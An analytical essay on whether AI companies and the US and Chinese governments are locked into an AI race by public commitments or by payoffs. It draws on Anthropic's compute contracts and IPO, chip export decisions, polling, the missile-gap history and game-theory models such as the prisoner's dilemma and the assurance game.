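| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract; otherwise Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract; otherwise Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for any capacity it fails to deliver |
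| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The $276.2 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft is less than a third of the total. *Anthropic, Amended*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that about $213.8 billion of the rest is subject to termination rights or depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money. For example, a $34.9 billion commitment to the company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its site. Tight credit could therefore release Anthropic from some of its commitments without Anthropic having to back down.

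Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their computing deal by giving notice. Anthropic can therefore get out of the spending, and SpaceX, which builds rival models, can cut off a competitor's computing power. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

A company that has committed to more computing power than it needs can also resell some of it. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic that it could use for its own AI, and Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at selling capacity to other companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts and paid significantly more for it than for comparable long-term capacity. A company with spare long-term capacity could then have rented it out at a profit, if its contract allowed that.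 But resale would help least if every laboratory slowed at once, because each would be trying to sell to the others.

A company can also keep its machines and use them for other work. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power going to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Anthropic's contracts likewise oblige it to pay, but not to train a more powerful model. It could raise the money by running existing models for customers, as long as they don't insist on newer ones.

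### Totals that were easier to drop

OpenAI's $1.4 trillion total covered roughly eight years and included both contracts and looser plans, such as a letter of intent under which Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the cut is smaller than it looks. Also in February, Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in place of the larger plan, as part of a funding round of about $110 billion.

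OpenAI lowered its announced spending total at almost the same time as it raised a record sum from investors. The cut may even have relieved investors who feared that the company had promised too much. A company that was escalating its commitment would have defended the larger figure, so OpenAI's retreat suggests that the announcement had constrained it very little.

### Is underinvesting the greater risk?

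Many executives defend the spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater, and that Google could find other uses for spare equipment. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little was the greater risk for Meta. That November, Altman said OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that a shortage would hurt the company more.

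Whether the executives are right depends on how much computing power earns when in use. If a dollar of capacity brings in *r* dollars when customers want it and nothing when they don't, it is worth buying when the chance of using it is above 1/*r*. Running models for customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Revenue was about $16.3 billion, so each dollar brought in almost $7, and an extra dollar of capacity was worth buying if the chance of using it was above about 15%. The executives have a strong case for this kind of capacity.

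The case is weaker for all the computing power that Anthropic buys, most of which goes to research and new models. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing power, which raises the required chance to 58%. These averages overstate the return on additional spending, because the last dollar spent usually earns less than the first. Underinvesting is much worse than overinvesting only if a company that falls behind permanently loses customers and researchers. That may be true, but the people who say so have already signed contracts for the spending, which gives them a reason to defend it.

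Amodei has been more cautious in public. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company that bought computing power expecting its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year could go bankrupt if the growth came a year late. Nine months later, Anthropic's spending commitments were about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though much of the money was not due until the 2030s.

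### Going public

A private company answers to a limited number of large investors, who usually complain in private. Once it lists, shareholders can sell on any trading day, and the share price continuously shows everyone what investors think. The company must also describe its risks to buyers. Before either laboratory had published its filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would describe the risk that the product might end civilisation. American law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but not over forecasts made in an initial public offering, so giving a target date in a prospectus carries more legal risk than giving one on a livestream.

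*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of the safety work OpenAI still had to do. Basu reports that later that month he said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that Altman expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. But safety may not have been the main reason, since OpenAI could raise money privately and avoided publishing its accounts by waiting.

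Anthropic went ahead with its IPO, and Karpf took this as a sign of its priorities, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". On 18 November the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares jumped on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

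AI shares were generally falling that autumn, and by the end of November Anthropic had lost much of its first-day value, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Credit may have been tightening too. Musk wrote in a post on 25 October, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that companies with little revenue apart from AI data centres could hardly borrow any more.

On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They should have fallen if shareholders punish a company for slowing down. One day's trading proves little, and six weeks is a short delay, but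 investors who fear that companies are spending too much may welcome a pause and punish a company that continues.

### Would a newcomer keep spending?

Anthropic is the best company for the newcomer test because it has published its contract terms. A newcomer who took over the company and its contracts today would almost certainly keep using the computing power, since the company would owe most of the money anyway. That choice would not show whether the contracts were wise, so the informative question is whether the newcomer would sign the next one.

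People who bought shares in the offering come closest to newcomers. The prospectus disclosed the commitments, and they still paid more than the company's bankers had expected. Anthropic's suppliers are less useful as evidence. Google and Amazon sell it computing power, own shares in it and have promised it up to $35 billion more. Google's money depends partly on revenue targets, and Amazon's arrives as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic might lose some of that money if it slowed. A newcomer would also count that loss as a cost of slowing, so it is a good reason to carry on.

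Anthropic's spending can be defended as a sound bet because the company has increased its commitments after good news. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, and a year later it spent 55% of its revenue. It also keeps some choices open by securing buildings and power early but delaying some chip purchases until it knows better what it needs, much like a company that pays for a test before deciding whether to finish a project. Buying too little has risks too. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that without enough capacity Anthropic would have to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more elsewhere.

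Anthropic could also survive a disappointing year. It had about $70 billion due in the 12 months after the end of September, roughly a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its cash, short-term investments and unused credit totaled $146.7 billion, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more.

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, so its revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover them. Another quarter of 47% growth, like the third, would nearly achieve that. But the third quarter added fewer dollars of revenue than the second, and computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and customers who provide much of that revenue can leave with little or no notice. The argument for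 escalation is that this gives Anthropic a reason to release stronger models quickly that it would not have if it had committed to spend less.

Anthropic's spending commitments lock it in by contract, which does not require anyone to be irrational. Escalation in the psychological sense would require its leaders to have explained away bad news, and about the worst news they had by December 2026 was a quarter of slower but still very fast growth. The evidence so far fits a risky bet better than a failing one.

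The SpaceX agreements may provide a clearer test in 2027. They cost about $3.1 billion a month, the largest monthly bill Anthropic discloses, and Anthropic can give notice on the first of them from January. Cape Fear Advisors assumes the company would drop this capacity before any other. If demand weakened and cheaper capacity arrived but Anthropic kept paying SpaceX, the evidence of escalation would be much stronger, because a newcomer would probably have given notice.

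## What Washington and Beijing have staked in public

A company can redefine a target when it misses the date, or look for an exit clause in a contract it regrets. Governments have fewer contracts to break, but they have made their claims about AI to whole nations. The American government has promised to win a race with China. The Chinese government has set many targets, but being first to build the most capable AI is not clearly among them.

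### The American promise to win

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan of more than 90 policy actions to speed up innovation, build AI infrastructure and strengthen America's position abroad. The White House's official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, begins "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to Asia Times, the plan itself compares the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Trump spoke that day at "Winning the AI Race", an event that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had organised (Claims Journal, 2025). He said that America "is going to win it" and that its policy would be to do "whatever it takes" to lead (VOV World).

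The Trump administration set no clear test for winning. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* pointed out that anyone could understand the goals of building a bomb before Hitler and putting a man on the moon, whereas AI developers cannot agree on what makes one model smarter than another. With a goal this vague, Trump could claim victory at almost any time or keep racing indefinitely, and voters would find it hard to tell whether he had broken his promise.

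Bessent has been more specific about losing. In April 2026 he put the American lead at three to six months, in remarks carried by ArcaMax. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the headline of an article by Seth (2026). He made his September claim that America can't pause because China won't at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart. He also warned there that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

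Bessent's reason for refusing a pause, that China won't pause, would no longer apply if China agreed to one and Washington could check that it had complied. But his warning about losing makes that condition almost impossible to meet. Suppose a joint pause would be worth 10 to the United States, and that it would lose 100 if China cheated and took the lead. The pause is worth accepting if the chance of cheating is below about 9%. If the loss would be 10,000, the chance has to be below 0.1%, which no inspectors could guarantee. An official who tells the public that defeat would be the end of everything will struggle to defend any agreement with imperfect inspections.

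Eight days after the Breitbart event, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026). This departed little from his earlier position. He had already said in May that American and Chinese delegations were discussing guardrails for AI (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In June he said China was willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", in remarks reproduced by Senator Banks's office (2026). By that reasoning, talks are a benefit of racing, so he can hold them without giving up the race.

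Trump has been more willing to agree to procedures than to limits. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had accepted that channel at the September summit, but said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Since neither leader had agreed to slow down, they did not have to explain away the promise to win.

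### How companies helped to build the argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when Beijing published a national plan for AI. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

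Companies that sold to the military used the argument to ask for larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which held a Pentagon contract worth $249 million, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page newspaper ad telling the new president that America must win the "AI War".

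Others used the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models would let China take the lead. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the planned AI strategy and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Officials made the same case. Sacks worried that America could lose the race if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, according to Fortune (2026).

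Companies that agreed the United States was racing China in AI still wanted opposite policies on chip exports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, so Washington should tighten its limits on chip sales to China. The Biden administration, which had introduced sweeping limits in October 2022, took a similar view. Nvidia said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

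*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that companies repeated the argument for years and often gained from it, but not that officials would have thought differently without them. China's 2017 plan was real, and some of those who warned about it, inside and outside government, believed what they were saying. The newsletter is also close to the dispute, since the article discloses that its main funder, a foundation, supported two of the research organisations behind the case for chip controls.

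### What Beijing has promised

China's 2017 AI plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and called for the country to build a "first-mover advantage" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, the last of which was for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

China's later plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its "AI+" policy for spreading the technology through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. According to Transformer, the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 five-year plan mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore.

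| Deadline | Goals with a number | Goals without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (2017 plan) | Core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan | Keeping pace with the most advanced countries |
| 2025 (2017 plan) | Core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan | Some technologies and uses that lead the world |
| 2027 (AI+) | More than 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents | AI broadly integrated into six fields |
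| 2030 (2017 plan) | Core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan | Being the world's primary centre of AI innovation |
| 2030 (AI+) | More than 90% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents | AI as a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 (AI+) | None | An "intelligent economy" and "smart society" |

These documents may not reveal everything Beijing wants. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) cites a Chinese academic who told a meeting in Tokyo that some people in China are interested in AGI but that it isn't driving Party policy. An expert speaking to foreigners has reasons to play down his government's ambitions. But the academic's account is consistent with the spending of Chinese companies, which invest a small fraction of what American ones do, though export controls are part of the reason.

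Beijing has also said publicly, in its AI+ policy, that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. In July 2026 China hosted the signing of an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 countries as founding members. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years and said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

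When American executives called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He did not say that China would refuse to slow down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology scholar, disputes the American assumption that it would, saying that Chinese authorities have checked more than 700 models before release and that developers there are liable for harm their models cause. His examples show that Beijing will place burdens on its AI companies for the sake of control, but not that it would limit how capable their models become, as a slowdown would require.

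Beijing has made few promises that anyone could shame it for missing. The output targets are precise, but officials decide which businesses count as the core AI industry, and the figures they have reported are well above the target for 2025. The 70% and 90% uptake targets depend on what counts as an AI agent. Nobody could prove that China had missed its goal of becoming the primary centre of innovation. Xi's promises to developing countries are the easiest to check, and foreign governments could complain if he broke them, but those promises don't concern frontier AI.

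China could therefore slow its most advanced work without missing any published target for AI. Its leaders would have more to lose by appearing to slow down on American orders. They have told their public for decades that foreign powers humiliated China and that technology is part of its revival, and they have criticised large countries' attempts to monopolise AI. Party elites might punish a leader who seemed to accept containment, though they have less power to do so under Xi than under his predecessors. A limit adopted by both countries or through the United Nations would be easier to defend than one proposed by Anthropic.

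### Blowback and the missile gap

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder, who later wrote the critique of audience costs with Borghard, described another way leaders can trap themselves. He was explaining why great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan kept expanding even after this had begun to harm them. On his account, groups that each wanted one part of the expansion supported one another's demands and justified the whole with exaggerated claims about national survival. Snyder called it blowback when such claims constrained the people who made them. Leaders may come to believe their own propaganda, or hand power to younger people who grew up believing it. The public may also believe it so firmly that leaders who know better are afraid to act on what they know.

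Blowback occurs when leaders persuade voters that a dispute is a matter of survival, so that voters resent any settlement, whether or not it breaks a promise. In the earlier example, a government would lose 20 by settling a dispute and another 15 if settling broke a public promise. Blowback raises the 20. Replacing the leader can remove the audience cost, but a successor who had promised nothing would still face blowback.

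The "missile gap" shows how this can happen in an arms race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets might have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. Journalists and Democratic senators accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. Spy flights had given Eisenhower good reason to doubt that the gap existed, but he couldn't reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

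In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House hurriedly distanced itself from the remark. By September, US intelligence agencies had used new satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy suffered no obvious political damage for having been wrong about the gap.

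Even so, Kennedy's administration expanded the missile programme, eventually settling on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type. Some White House advisers thought several hundred would be enough, but McNamara believed that 1,000 was the smallest number he could defend in Congress. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributed the size of the build-up largely to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. The missile gap claim had strengthened everyone who wanted more missiles, and they were still there after the gap was found not to exist. How much the claim contributed is harder to say, since Kennedy had other reasons to build missiles, including the 1961 crisis with the Soviets over Berlin.

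The history of the AI race argument resembles Snyder's account in some ways. Fear of China helped military contractors seek larger defence budgets, developers seek lighter regulation and Anthropic seek chip controls. In early 2025, OpenAI used China to argue for everything it wanted from the administration. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies asked for a slowdown, and the same administration flatly rejected it, citing the race with China, according to Curi and Caputo.

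But this may not be blowback. Officials may have preferred rapid growth from the start and found the companies' old argument a convenient reply. There is also little sign that they can no longer see the risks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent was privately alarmed in May 2026 by how slowly the administration was making AI policy. If he and his colleagues felt trapped by the race argument, it was more likely because of what others believed than because they had deceived themselves.

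American rhetoric can also constrain people in China. According to Transformer, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 said the American plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules. Xiao, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race makes it politically difficult to cooperate "without appearing to concede advantage". If Chinese officials then resist cooperation, American officials will take this as proof that China won't slow down.

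### Selling chips to the rival

Chip sales to China are a test of whether the promise to win has constrained American policy. Chinese developers lack advanced chips more than anything else, and the 2025 action plan called for denying adversaries access to advanced computing power. The Trump administration nevertheless allowed sales of such chips twice, which a government bound by that position should have found politically difficult.

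In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia expected the ban to cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July, a week before releasing its AI Action Plan, the administration said it would license the sales after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the ban as leverage in trade talks. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

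In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the sales revenue going to the U.S. government. By American regulators' measure, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, but he did not allow Nvidia to sell its newest chips in China.

The officials did not present either decision as a retreat from the race. Sacks had long argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. He defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and by that definition selling chips to China is a way to win. Some officials also doubted that the race had an end point. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and if he was right, Washington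 had less reason to keep chips from Beijing.

The criticism came mainly from elites. In July 2025, 20 security experts and former officials, including Trump's former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, called the H20 decision a "strategic misstep". The Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China also objected. After the H200 decision, Democratic senators condemned the sales, and Amodei compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill, sponsored by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress block such sales.

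Almost all the Republicans on that committee voted to limit their own president's discretion, a real political cost, but he did not restore the old policy. In June 2026, according to Senator Banks's office, the administration still had strict controls on the most advanced chips but was avoiding the blanket bans of the Biden years. There is also little sign that ordinary voters cared. Most of the critics had wanted tight controls all along and were not objecting mainly to inconsistency, so their anger is what Snyder and Borghard would expect from people who dislike the policy.

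The episode shows that a vague promise to win is compatible with opposite policies. It is weaker evidence that such a promise is compatible with a slowdown, because selling chips to China enriched a powerful American company and did not require any laboratory to hold back. An official who slowed American development would have to persuade people that winning can include going slower, while companies that wanted to continue paid for advertisements arguing the opposite.

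Beijing's response suggests that reaching AGI first is not its overriding goal. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. A government that wanted the most capable models as soon as possible would have welcomed the chips. Beijing evidently cared more about reducing its dependence on American suppliers, even if that slowed its own developers for a time.

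### Would the public punish a slowdown?

Polls suggest most Americans would accept slower AI progress. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours American leadership in AI, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Yet most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. They did not have to choose between the two aims in the survey, so they may not have seen them as conflicting.

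The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of those surveyed, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute has an interest in this result, and respondents were not asked what to do if China went ahead.

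In June 2026 R. David Edelman, a former Obama official, said on the Brookings podcast that AI was "polling mostly underwater", meaning that more Americans disliked it than liked it. He thought the politics of AI had changed immensely in six months, chiefly because of opposition to data centres. People who object to a data centre near their home may want it built elsewhere without wanting its builder to train weaker models. Still, a president who slowed AI development in 2026 would have had a more sympathetic public than one who did so when Trump promised to win.

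Chinese opinion is harder to judge. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. It also cites a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, who ranked AI that escapes human control below nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as a threat to humanity's survival. People with these views might see little reason for a slowdown, but trusting AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting China to be first to build the next version of it.

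None of these polls measures an audience cost, because pollsters asked people which policy they prefer, not how they would judge a leader who broke a promise. An experiment could measure it by adapting the design that Levy and colleagues used for a war. Some people would read about a president who promised to win the AI race and then slowed down, and others about a president who slowed down without promising anything. Further versions could vary whether China also slowed down and what reason the president gave. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment in either country.

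The closest evidence on how Americans would judge a president who backed down from a promise to win the AI race is an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They showed some participants arguments about an AI arms race with China, such as a nationalist case for staying ahead or a warning that the race could lead to war. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people leaned towards both. People with those views might forgive a president who slowed down together with China, but the experiment did not test reactions to a president who had promised to win, and it took place before most people had used a chatbot.

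## Whether words or payoffs keep the competitors going

AI companies have broken several promises with few consequences, and most American voters seem ready to accept slower development. Companies and governments may still be racing because investors, officials or other smaller audiences hold them to their public statements. Or they might race just as hard if they had never said anything in public.

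### What lock-in requires

For its own words to keep a company or government in the race, four things must be true:

- It has taken a public position clear enough that others can see it retreat.
- People it answers to would notice a retreat and punish it.
- The penalty is large enough, beside everything else at stake, to change the decision.
- It has no cheap excuse for retreating.

Many positions in AI, such as Trump's promise to win, are vague. But people remember the gist of a statement, not only its wording. Anyone who had heard Bessent rule out a pause would notice if he later announced one, even if it was unclear what winning meant.

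There is little evidence of audiences punishing AI companies for backing down, though the heaviest penalties may be hidden because leaders avoid incurring them. Most of the recorded retreats were also from promises of restraint, and an audience that punishes those retreats pushes companies to slow down. Only people who want speed can lock a company into racing, and few companies have risked disappointing them. Talk of slowing down unsettled some customers, but apparently not Anthropic's shareholders.

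The embarrassment of backing down could sway even a company worth more than a trillion dollars because, as in the earlier example of a leader in a dispute, it only has to outweigh the difference in payoff between carrying on and stopping. The person deciding may also have different priorities from the company. A chief executive who expects to be forced out after a humiliating reversal may care more about that than about a few per cent of the share price. Embarrassment could therefore be decisive for someone who is nearly undecided, but probably not for someone who badly wants to lead.

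AI competitors can easily find excuses to back down. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, citing new information removed the penalty for backing out, and an AI company can cite a worrying test result or a security breach. But participants heard only the president's account, and in politics opponents would call the information old or exaggerated. Officials who have said that defeat would be an existential catastrophe also have fewer excuses.

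If each of the four requirements had a 70% chance of being met, and they were independent, all four would be met only 24% of the time. They are probably positively correlated, since a vague position is also easy to excuse, so the true figure would be higher, but an argument that needs all four is still fragile.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The rival explanation is that competitors race because of what they stand to gain and lose, whatever they have said. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The model assumes that one of them will reach AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning.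 If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 20% and *c* is 10. In each cell of the table, the first number is country 1's expected payoff and the second is country 2's.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
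| Country 1 accelerates | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If country 2 holds back, country 1 gets 74 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If country 2 accelerates, country 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 26 by holding back. Country 1 therefore does better by accelerating in either case, and the same is true of country 2. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* rises to 40, the payoffs change.

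| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, because 60 is more than 44, but still prefers to accelerate if the other accelerates. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The game is stable when both countries hold back and also when both race.

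The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when *c* passes (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is a country's gain in expected winnings from accelerating alone. Here that gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above this gain divided by *c*. With *c* at 40, that threshold is 24/40, or 60%. In a prisoner's dilemma the threshold is above 1, so no amount of trust is enough.

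In a second version of the model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 10 again, each country picks one pace and keeps to it, and AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round. Mutual restraint is then stable if steady development earns about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance of AGI is one in two, the difference has to be 14, so restraint gets harder as AGI seems closer.

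In the model, governments direct their companies and both countries see the same risks. Neither assumption fits well, because in September 2026 American company leaders were asking for a slowdown that their government rejected.

A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), uses a similar model to argue that the race is already an assurance game. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much trust each side needs. One reader replied that a leader might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a leader would prefer a joint pause only if the risk were much higher.

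### Racing at a loss

Competitors can have reason to race even when they expect to lose by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) considers two players who could each deploy AGI. Suppose the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy. If it is safe, whoever deploys it first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it is unsafe, each player loses 200. Deploying first is then worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 200 − 10 = −60, while letting the rival deploy is worth −½ × 200 = −100. Each player would rather deploy than let the rival do so, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

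If the disaster would cost each player 400 instead, the two figures become −160 and −200, and the advantage of going first is still 40. The expected cost of the disaster cancels out because a player bears it whether it leads or follows. Each player therefore has a reason to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment is worth its risk only when the prize is above 220, or above 420 if the disaster costs 400. Tan calls the range from 20 up to the higher threshold the suicide region, and it grows with the size of the disaster.

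A player who thinks its own AI is safer has a stronger reason to go first. If it thinks the rival's AI has a 40% chance of being safe, letting the rival deploy is worth −120, and the advantage of going first grows from 40 to 60. The extra 20 is Tan's "saviour premium", which does grow with the size of the disaster. Companies that say they must lead to make AI safe may therefore race harder the more they fear AI.

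However, Tan assumes that a player who waits will see its rival deploy. The same cancellation appears in the two tables above, where accelerating against an accelerating rival gains 24 whether *c* is 10 or 40. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, the size of the disaster matters again. With a loss of 200, waiting is better if the chance that the rival also waits is above 40%. With a loss of 400, that threshold falls to 20%. A bigger disaster makes restraint easier as long as each player thinks the other might wait, so the model shows the danger of treating a rival's race as inevitable.

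*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a company's chance of being first. When the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

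A more hopeful result of the model is that if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it expected careless rivals to carry on even if it paused. But the promise had given them little reason to slow down, because Anthropic judged for itself when the promise applied.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition doesn't always speed up AI deployment, because companies may delay it to learn from their rivals' experiments.

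### Why the difference matters

Public promises can change which game the competitors are playing. In the assurance game above, suppose both governments have promised to win and would each lose 20 in audience costs by holding back. Holding back together is now worth 40 to each, while accelerating alone is still worth 44, so both accelerate and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. If the penalty is only 10, they can still hold back together, but each has to be 85% sure that the other will hold back, instead of 60%.

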